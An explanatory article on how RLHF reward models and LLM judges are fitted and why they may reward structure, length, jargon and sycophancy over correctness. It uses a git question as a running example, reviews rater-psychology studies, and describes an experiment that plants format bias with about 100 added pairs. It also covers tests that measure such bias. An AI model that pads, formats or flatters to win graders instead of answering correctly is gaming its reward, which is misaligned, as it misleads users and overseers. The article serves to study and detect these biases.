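# Why reward models may favour structure, jargon and self-analysis, and how to test whether a response answers the question

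## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's choices between responses. Developers use it because a language model trained only to continue internet text does not reliably do what a user asks. They collect comparisons because nobody has a formula for a good reply that a computer could optimise directly. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which yields a preference pair. The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. Finally, they train the assistant, called the policy, to produce responses that score well.

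The reward model's score stands in for human judgement. Because good answers often contain headings, technical vocabulary or visible reflection, the model can score those features highly even when a short correct answer would serve the user better. Anyone who trains or judges an assistant therefore needs to know whether a response scored well because it answered the question or because it resembled responses that usually do.

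### A question about git

Suppose a programmer asks which command in git, a program that records successive versions of a project, undoes the last commit but keeps the changes. (A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files.) Response A is the single line `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. Response B recommends `git revert HEAD` in several paragraphs under headings, uses terms such as "index" and "reflog", and ends by reflecting on its own approach.

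Response A is right. *Reset Demystified*, a chapter of Git's online handbook, explains the command through three collections of files: the last commit, found through a pointer named HEAD; the index, which holds the proposed next commit; and the working directory, where the user edits. With `--soft`, the command moves the current branch back one commit and leaves the index and working directory unchanged, so the user can immediately commit the same changes again. Plain `git reset HEAD~1` also leaves the edited files alone, but it takes the changes out of the index. That answer is also right, so an answer key that accepted only the first would be too strict.

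Response B's command, `git revert`, records new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, according to Git's manual page. The last commit therefore stays in the history, and a new commit removes the user's changes from the working files. The user could still recover them from the history, but had asked to keep them.

### Collecting the comparisons

The standard account of the training pipeline comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to supply the human side of it. The work had three stages:

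1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. For a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of four gives six preference pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team fitted the reward model to these pairs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its reward on about 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

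The contractors preferred the largest resulting model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among its remaining mistakes.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes interfaces in which labellers mark how much better one response is on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce that mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the preference pair doesn't record how strong the preference was. Meta kept the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

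Labellers also judge the chosen response only against the alternatives shown and, as Lambert points out, every response in a comparison may be wrong. If a labeller saw Response B next to a third response that told the user to delete the whole repository, the labeller would be right to choose B, and the resulting pair would count in B's favour even though B is wrong.

Labellers also disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Other people wrote most of the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misread what the user wanted.

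It is hard to tell how closely today's leading assistants follow this recipe. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that outsiders do not know how much of the feedback in the latest systems comes from humans and how much from AI.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

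P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores the reward model gives them. P is the predicted probability that a person shown both responses would choose A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point more than B, its chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 2.7.

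Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. For each preference pair they compute a loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

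The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when their scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point lower. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

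The loss does not include the labeller's reasons for choosing a response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many chosen responses share a trait, such as high detail or a polite tone, the model may give that trait more weight on all prompts, including those where it is irrelevant.

The fit is also far from perfect. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so it may be near the best possible with such data. But the predictions were still wrong in more than a quarter of comparisons, and we can't tell from overall accuracy whether those comparisons have something in common.

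### What a score means

Suppose a reward model gives Response A a score of 0.4 and Response B a score of 1.4. The predicted chance that a person prefers B, the wrong answer, is 73%. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The training data therefore cannot determine whether B's score should be 1.4 or 101.4.

The added constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, because each comparison normally involves two responses to the same prompt. If a response to the git question scores 1.4 and a poem written for another prompt scores 3, the poem isn't necessarily the better response. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If labellers only compared poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that their reward model's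 scores for the human demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model's score for a single response is not the probability that the response is correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, and a developer who wants to use the score as a measure of confidence has to add a separate calibration step. Descriptions of reward models are sometimes unclear about this. Lambert writes at one point that they output the probability of a text being "of high quality", by which he means the probability that it is the chosen answer in a pair. The formula gives that probability only from the difference between two scores, so the safe comparison when testing a reward model is between two responses to the same prompt.

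### Reward models, LLM judges and benchmarks

A reward model is one of two common kinds of grader. The other is the LLM judge, a language model that follows written instructions to score responses or choose between them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies biases in both. Its reward models take a question and one response and return a number, while its LLM judges take a question and two responses and return a choice.

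Reinforcement learning requires a number for each response the policy produces, which a reward model supplies. Developers more often use LLM judges to compare finished assistants, by counting how many times the judge picks one assistant's responses over another's. But Lambert notes that many developers now use judges instead of reward models to create preference data, so a judge's biases can also affect training.

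A judge's instructions can at least be read. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat assistants. Under this prompt, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but should not let length influence the verdict. These instructions can conflict, because depth and detail usually take more words. On the git question, a judge that applied the list literally could mark Response A down for lacking depth that the user didn't need.

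A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks test assistants, and several of these, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use an LLM judge to score the responses. An assistant's high score on such a benchmark can therefore reflect the judge's flaws. Other benchmarks, such as RewardBench, test the graders.

Developers now also use rewards that do not rely on learned preferences. For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes. Where no such check exists, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the program check as a special case of a rubric, with correctness as the only criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey,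 reports that rubrics complement program checks on problems with a known answer and extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions.

A script could check answers to the git question by running each recommended command in a scratch repository, then confirming that the branch had moved back by one commit and that the files were unchanged. Response A would pass and Response B would fail, regardless of their headings. Most requests for advice or explanation can't be checked this way, so their reward still depends on a learned score or on a judge's reading of a rubric.

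### What counts as a surface feature

A surface feature is a property of a response that can change without changing the response's answer to the question or its correctness. Rewriting the response can show whether a property is a surface feature. Without its headings, extra terms and closing reflection, Response B would still recommend `git revert HEAD` and still be wrong, and Response A would still be right if all three were added. They are therefore surface features here, but the command is not, because changing it changes the answer.

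Bharadwaj and colleagues give pairs of this sort for a question about the health benefits of exercise. In the structure pair, one version names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other puts the same three benefits in a numbered list, so the pair easily passes the test. The jargon pair changes the content slightly as well as the vocabulary. In the plain version, exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. In the technical version, it promotes "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells, which is a mechanism the plain version doesn't mention.

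Whether a term is jargon also depends on the question. "Index" and "reflog" are both git terms. Someone trying to recover a lost commit may well need the word "reflog", which refers to a local record of where branches have pointed, but the user who asked for one command doesn't need it.

Numbered steps are a harder case because their order carries content. The handbook chapter on `git reset` ends its explanation with a numbered list. The command first moves the branch, and stops there with `--soft`. It then makes the index match, and stops there unless the user chose `--hard`. Last, it makes the working directory match. Changing the order would make the explanation false, but removing the numerals does not, since the sentences above keep the same order without them. Three short steps can therefore do without numbering. But if readers must type fifteen commands one after another, or go back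 and repeat the fourth, they could easily lose their place in continuous prose and do the wrong thing, so numbering helps make the answer usable.

So the test applies to a particular response to a particular question, and one cannot list surface features in advance. Bharadwaj and colleagues allow for this by describing the fault as favouring lists "even when prose is more suitable". Someone has to judge what is suitable before a preference for lists can count as an error. The git pair needs no such judgement, since B is wrong, but its two responses differ in both correctness and presentation. If a grader scores B higher, it has made a mistake, but the score doesn't show which of B's features earned the points.

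## Where the preference for surface features comes from

The common explanation for why reward models give surface features high scores runs in four steps:

1. Whoever labels the preference pairs favours responses with a certain feature, such as a list.
2. The feature often accompanies good answers, so even a labeller who cares only about quality will tend to choose it.
3. The feature is easier to detect than quality, and the reward model comes to rely on it.
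4. Too few training pairs separate the feature from quality, so training doesn't correct the model.

A reward model could learn to favour lists even if labellers have no preference for them. If lists often accompany good answers, the answers labellers prefer will still tend to contain lists. Research on labellers' preference for surface features also deals mostly with human raters, whereas in Skywork, an open dataset for training reward models, another reward model chose most of the preferred answers.

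### What sways human raters

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what goes into a single rating of quality. One group of crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, the same responses contained. The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstating what the request said lowered it much less.

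Raters may have missed the factual errors, since checking facts takes work. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound assertive or uncertain, or to use technical or simple language. They then checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in uncertain responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The uncertain responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

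Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues could not say which way the influence ran. Raters may like assertive responses, or they may rate responses as more assertive because they already think they are good. There is some evidence that one judgement can affect another in this way. When the team included responses written for a different prompt, raters marked them down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, although the instructions asked them to judge accuracy regardless of the prompt.

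Preferring complex responses is less clearly an error. The researchers found fewer factual mistakes in the more complex responses, so a rater would have had some reason to treat complexity as a sign of accuracy in this sample.

Responses that win human votes are also more likely to contain formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies. Winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The gaps in formatting were wider on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge. Of the responses GPT-4 preferred, 57.2% contained a list and 32.1% contained bold text, compared with 43.0% and 9.3% of the others.

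These are raw shares. A stronger model may write better answers and also use more lists, in which case responses with lists would win more often even if no voter noticed the lists. Zhang and colleagues found weaker effects in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and they suggest that asking for specific qualities reduces the bias. The effect is weaker for bold text, but the gap for lists (34.2% against 23.3%) is wider in UltraFeedback than in the Arena votes.

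### Technical detail, long words and apparent effort

Psychologists have studied related effects with explanations written by people. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked readers to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each also included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the explanation.

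One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation said that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others. The version with neuroscience added that brain scans traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that such additions raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they contained the irrelevant material. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with 13,800 participants, confirmed the effect among laypeople but found it mild.

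In another series of experiments by Weisberg's group, participants chose directly between a good and a bad explanation, which is closer to the task of labelling preference pairs. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain had this effect, even without technical vocabulary, so these readers may have responded more to the suggestion of a deeper cause than to the jargon.

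The effect also depends on the reader. Väth and colleagues ran one of the original items as a classroom exercise with 887 students, who rated the good explanation higher on average without the brain material (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28). Ratings of the bad explanation hardly changed. In the team's online study of 430 people, the irrelevant neuroscience mainly raised ratings among participants with less expertise. Someone who labels answers to the git question without knowing git is in a similar position, because they can't tell whether the reflog that Response B mentions has anything to do with the question.

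Several studies that Väth and colleagues cite suggest that added length does not account for the effect. But *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people also tend to prefer longer explanations, and ones that attach an empty label to the thing they explain.

Daniel Oppenheimer, then a psychologist at Princeton, found the opposite for long words in five experiments with texts such as graduate school applications, translations of Descartes and sociology dissertations. The Daily Princetonian's *Simple writing best, study finds* (2005) reports that needless complexity lowered readers' evaluations, which Oppenheimer attributed to the difficulty of reading the text. In one experiment, described in Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less intelligent*, the researchers replaced every word of nine or more letters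 in a dissertation abstract with a shorter synonym from a thesaurus. The 35 Stanford undergraduates who took part thought the author of the simplified version was more intelligent.

The two sets of results are compatible. Oppenheimer changed the words but kept the claims, and asked readers to judge the author's intelligence. Weisberg added a claim, and asked readers to judge how satisfying the explanation was. A person could find "adipocyte lipolysis" tiresome to read and still give an answer credit for naming a mechanism. It is therefore unsafe to assume that human labellers like jargon. The correlation that Hosking and colleagues found does not establish that they do, because the model was told to write like an expert or as if for a child, which changed more than vocabulary.

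The psychological research closest to a preference for self-analysis is about apparent effort. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) varied how much effort a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour seemed to have taken, and found that people sometimes treat effort as a sign of quality. A labeller might likewise reward a response that shows deliberation because it seems to have taken more work.

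This is a conjecture, and the original finding is not very secure. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2023 attempt as mixed. The attempt supported the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment was inconclusive. The poem is the closest of the three to a chatbot's response. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) found that people's tendency to infer quality from effort was easy to change, for instance by first exposing them to the idea that good art takes talent.

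### Who labelled the Skywork data

The most direct figures on training data come from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who examined a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. When exactly one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. They describe these as the choices of human annotators, but people made only a small part of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, give the make-up of the original dataset:

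| Part of the dataset | Pairs | How the winner was determined |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule applied to safety labels |

For each Magpie prompt, a Llama model wrote five responses and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Liu and colleagues list the annotators of WildGuardMix as human, but they formed the pairs themselves by a rule under which a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer wins otherwise. HelpSteer2, less than 9% of the total, is the only part in which people judged how good the responses were.

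Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the dataset, from which Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark. ArmoRM's scores still determined the preferred response in roughly 70% of the remaining pairs. If the sample of 2,500 is typical, the 65.5% mostly reflects how ArmoRM scores responses, and reflects the psychology of human raters only indirectly, through what ArmoRM learned from human preferences.

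ArmoRM does not seem to favour lists themselves. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on responses with and without particular formats, those with bold text won 98% of the time, but those with lists won only 50.5%. The responses with lists in the Skywork data may therefore have won because of something else they contained, such as bold text or correct working. Half of the Magpie pairs are mathematics problems, where a list may set out the steps of a solution. Nobody has tested these explanations on the Skywork pairs, and ArmoRM may behave differently on mathematics than on the chat prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test.

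Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM, the labelling model, often gave higher scores to responses from a small Llama model than to those from much larger ones. They suspected a bias and subtracted a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores when they selected pairs for the dataset.

### From selection rates to points of reward

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a selection rate becomes a preference in the reward model. Imagine a reward model that can detect only one thing about a response, namely whether it is structured, and that adds w points if it is. When exactly one response in a pair is structured, the score gap is w, so the predicted chance that the structured response wins is sigmoid(w). If structured responses actually win a share p of such pairs, the average loss on them is:

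loss = −p × log sigmoid(w) − (1 − p) × log(1 − sigmoid(w))

The slope of this loss with respect to w is sigmoid(w) − p. The loss is therefore lowest when sigmoid(w) equals p, which means that

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

For structure, w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64 points. For jargon, w = ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18 points. Pairs in which both responses are structured, or neither is, don't affect w because the points cancel out.

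A bonus of 0.64 points can reverse a modest advantage in content. If a reward model gave Response A half a point for having the right git command and Response B 0.64 points for its headings, B would score 0.14 points higher. The weights for structure and jargon should not be added together for a response that has both. Structured responses may often contain jargon, in which case each weight already includes part of the other's effect.

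Learning a bonus for structure also reduces the training loss much more than learning one for jargon. On the pairs where the feature differs, the structure bonus lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.644, while the jargon bonus lowers it only to 0.689.

A real reward model reads the whole response, so its weights could be quite different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labellers pay no attention to structure and choose the better answer 75.8% of the time. Suppose also that when only one response is structured, it is the better answer in 80% of cases. The structured response will then win this share of the pairs:

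0.8 × 0.758 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.655

That matches the observed 65.5%, even though these labellers have no preference for structure. A reward model that could always recognise the better answer would learn to add ln(0.758 / 0.242) = 1.14 points for it and nothing for structure, while a model that could not recognise it would add 0.64 points for structure. Actual models fall in between, and the worse a model is at judging content, the more it gains by relying on structure.

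Surface features are easier for a reward model to detect than errors in content. A model can detect a numbered list from a few characters, but recognising when `git revert HEAD` is the wrong command requires some knowledge of git.

### Why the comparisons don't settle the reward

In the invented example, the plain response was the better one in a fifth of the pairs. Suppose instead that the structured response was better every time. Three quite different reward functions would then fit the data equally well:

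- 1.14 points for the better answer and nothing for structure
- nothing for the better answer and 1.14 points for structure
- 0.57 points for each

All three functions give a gap of 1.14 points in every training pair, so they have the same loss. Twice as many pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. They differ only on a pair like the git one, where the plain response is better. The first function scores Response A 1.14 points higher, the second scores Response B 1.14 points higher, and the third scores them equally.

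Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters. Some differences between these functions are harmless, such as a constant added to every score for a given prompt. But rewarding structure instead of quality changes which response wins on pairs that were not in the training data.

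The fourth step of the argument is therefore strictly true only if the better response in every pair is also the one with more of the feature. In practice the worse response sometimes has more of it, and the outcome then depends on how many such pairs there are and whether the model can detect quality in them. Skywork includes some by design. About a tenth of the dataset consists of OffsetBias pairs, in which the rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors.

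Researchers can also isolate the effect of a feature by rewriting responses so that only that feature changes. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the human preference for structure was stronger than in the training sample, and the preference for jargon was weaker. They suggest that isolated features may be easier to notice. But the labellers also differed, because people judged the rewritten pairs, whereas ArmoRM and GPT-4 had labelled most of the training data. Either isolating the features or changing the labellers could explain the result.

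### Adding a bias on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested how much data it takes to create a format bias. They started from UltraFeedback and removed every pair in which either response contained one of the formats under study, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had a list, or bold text, and the rejected one did not. They trained reward models on the different mixtures and measured how often each model scored a response with the format above one without it, counting ties as half:

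| Added pairs, relative to the base data | Win rate for lists | Win rate for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the win rate for lists by about 20 percentage points. The test used 200 responses for each format, so a change of 20 points is not noise, though differences of two or three points between rows may be.

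The formula for w helps explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. The response with the format won every added pair, so p was 1 and the ratio p / (1 − p) had no upper limit. Each further pass over those pairs would have raised the weight, which stayed finite only because training stopped. The base data had no pairs that could lower it, because Zhang and colleagues had removed every example of the format.

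Ordinary preference data is less one-sided. In the Skywork sample, the structured response lost about a third of the relevant pairs, and each of those pairs lowered the weight. The experiment therefore shows that a small, consistent set of examples can create a strong bias, but not how strong a bias to expect from a typical dataset.

The first row of the table shows that the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time with no formatted examples in its training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing such examples does not completely remove the bias. The evidence for this is modest, because the figure is only about two standard errors above 50%. If the bias is real, part of it may come from a source that the four-step argument leaves out, the language model underlying the reward model. That model was an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 that used bold text in 54%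 of its own AlpacaEval responses.

### When length and structure carry information

The main objection to calling these preferences biases is that longer or more structured responses are often better. A longer response usually contains more information, and a labeller may prefer it for that reason.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this view. They propose that an evaluator's judgement of quality depends on two components:

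quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much information the response contains that can't be predicted from the prompt.

A test of the proposal used GPT-4 as both writer and judge, comparing its ordinary responses with versions written under special instructions. A response pasted three times, which made it longer without adding information, lost to the original more often than it won. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost. When GPT-4 was told only to give more or less detail, its detailed responses beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. Telling it to be detailed, relevant and logical raised its win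 rate against its own ordinary responses from 50% to 70.2%.

These results count against the idea that the judge rewarded length alone. They support the formula less firmly, because they show that each component affects the win rate but not that the two add up as Hu and colleagues assume. The results also come from an LLM judge. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a response of more than 500 words, while the human evaluation favoured a concise one.

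Lamparth and colleagues allow for the same objection by calling a feature spurious only if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are fixed. Length often isn't spurious by this definition, because it correlates with useful information that the other features don't capture.

So a reward model that tends to score longer responses higher isn't necessarily making a mistake. But information mass does not measure whether the user needed the information. Suppose someone added three accurate paragraphs about the index and the working directory to Response A's single line. On Hu and colleagues' account, the longer version should win because it contains more information, all of it relevant to git, even though the user asked only which command to run.

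Evaluators can also prefer a structured response when the structure adds no information. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to name five countries that start with S. One response gave five on a single line, separated by commas. The other gave an introductory sentence and then put its five countries in a numbered list. Both were correct, and GPT-4 preferred the numbered list.

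## Testing a reward model for structure, length and jargon

Researchers usually measure how much a grader rewards a single feature through counterfactual rewriting, in which a language model produces versions of one response that differ only in that feature.

### Rewriting a response twice

The simplest test is to have a language model add jargon to a response, changing nothing else, and then compare the scores of the original and the rewrite. But language models often make other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whichever feature it is told to change. The rewrite might then score higher because of its spelling.

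Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, taking the feature out again. Both rewritten versions then contain the corrections, which no longer affect the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted this method and added human votes. The full test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and obtain an ordinary response to each.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response with more of the feature.
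3. Have it rewrite the result with less of the feature.
4. Give both rewritten versions to the grader, and set the original aside.
5. Ask people to choose between the same two versions.

Suppose an answer to the git question contains a typing error and scores 2.0. A rewrite that adds jargon and corrects the error scores 2.7. When that version is rewritten back into plain language, with the error still corrected, it scores 2.5. Jargon therefore accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.7-point increase, and the other 0.5 came from changes that both rewrites share, such as correcting the error.

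Reber and colleagues showed that such changes affect a reward model's scores by reversing the sentiment of some responses and then restoring it. The distribution of scores shifted from the original, which would not have happened if the rewrites had changed only sentiment.

They also proved that comparing the two rewrites correctly gives the feature's average effect on the score under two assumptions. The language model must make the same kinds of unintended change whether it is adding the feature or removing it, and those changes must affect the score equally in both versions. The first assumption is doubtful for jargon, because the model may introduce new facts when it adds technical terms, as with "adipocyte lipolysis", and drop facts when it simplifies a text.

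The proof is about the average difference in points, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues measure how often each version wins. Unintended changes that favour either version at random will pull this win rate towards 50%, so it may understate a real preference.

### Skew and miscalibration

For each pair i, let g_i be 1 if the grader prefers the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. With a reward model, g_i is 1 when that version has the higher score. Let h_i be 1 if most of the human voters prefer the same version, and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs, the two measures are:

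skew = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N

miscalibration = (|g_1 − h_1| + |g_2 − h_2| + … + |g_N − h_N|) / N

Replacing g_i with h_i in the formula for skew gives the human skew. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a grader's skew should ideally be close to the human skew, since people may have good reason to like a feature. Miscalibration here means the rate at which the grader disagrees with the human majority, not the inaccuracy of predicted probabilities.

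Imagine that a reward model prefers the jargon version in 70 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in 40. If both prefer it in 25 pairs, the choices divide as follows:

| | People prefer jargon | People prefer plain |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers jargon | 25 | 45 |
| Model prefers plain | 15 | 15 |

The model and people disagree on 45 + 15 = 60 pairs, so miscalibration is 60%. With the same skews, it could have been as low as 30% or as high as 90%. If the model's 70 pairs included all 40 in which people preferred jargon, they would disagree on only 30. If the 70 included only 10 of those 40, the smallest possible overlap, they would disagree on 90.

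Both measures are needed. Skew shows whether the model chooses jargon more often than people do, but a model with the same 40% skew as people could still disagree with them on 80 pairs. Miscalibration counts the disagreements but doesn't show which version the model favours.

If the model's choices were unrelated to the human choices, the expected rate of disagreement would be m(1 − h) + h(1 − m), where m is the model's skew and h is the human skew. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, so the model does slightly worse than one that picked its 70 pairs at random.

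### Where reward models and people differ

In a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this test to five features. For structure, length and jargon, they used 100 single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena. For vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones, they used 100 questions about language-processing research. For sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, they generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion. GPT-4o wrote all the responses and rewrites.

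The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them all on the Skywork data. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Three people voted on each pair and could declare a tie. Most voters were crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required expertise. The votes produced a clear majority for 95 of the structure pairs, 91 of the jargon pairs and 89 of the length pairs.

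Averaged over the four reward models, the results were:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | below the human skew | about 50% | about 41% |

The limit for length follows from the other rows and the average miscalibration over all five features, which was 39.4%.

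The reward models preferred the jargon version in slightly less than half of the pairs, while people rejected it in about four out of five. The models therefore didn't favour jargon outright, but they didn't share people's dislike of it either. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on 48.5% of pairs at these rates, which is about how often they did disagree. The models' choices therefore gave no sign of which questions people thought deserved a technical answer.

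People, however, preferred the structured version about as often as the models did. Removing the preference for structure from a reward model would therefore probably make the model agree less with human voters.

But low miscalibration doesn't show that the models can identify the pairs where prose is better. Most of the agreement comes from both sides choosing structure nearly every time. If each side chose structure in 89.5% of pairs and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The observed 15% is not much lower, and with 95 pairs the difference could easily be due to chance.

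Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two versions correlated with which version was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The signs matter more, because the model tended to prefer the version with more of a feature, while people on average slightly preferred the version with less. Structure was an exception to this average, as people liked it.

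The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, whereas people preferred it in about half.

The human majorities were often narrow. The paper reports agreement rates that count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 80.7% for structure, 77.3% for jargon and 71.9% for length, which means the vote was unanimous in about 42%, 32% and 16% of pairs. Three different voters could have reversed many of the length results. Random reversals push miscalibration towards 50%, so part of the figure for length may reflect disagreement among people.

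### Setting style against correctness

The versions in each of these pairs are meant to be equally correct. A developer also needs to know whether a surface feature can make the reward model score a wrong answer above a right one.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct response, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the response false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false response, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

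Their benchmark repeats this kind of comparison over 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response in most pairs, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept a right one and a wrong one.

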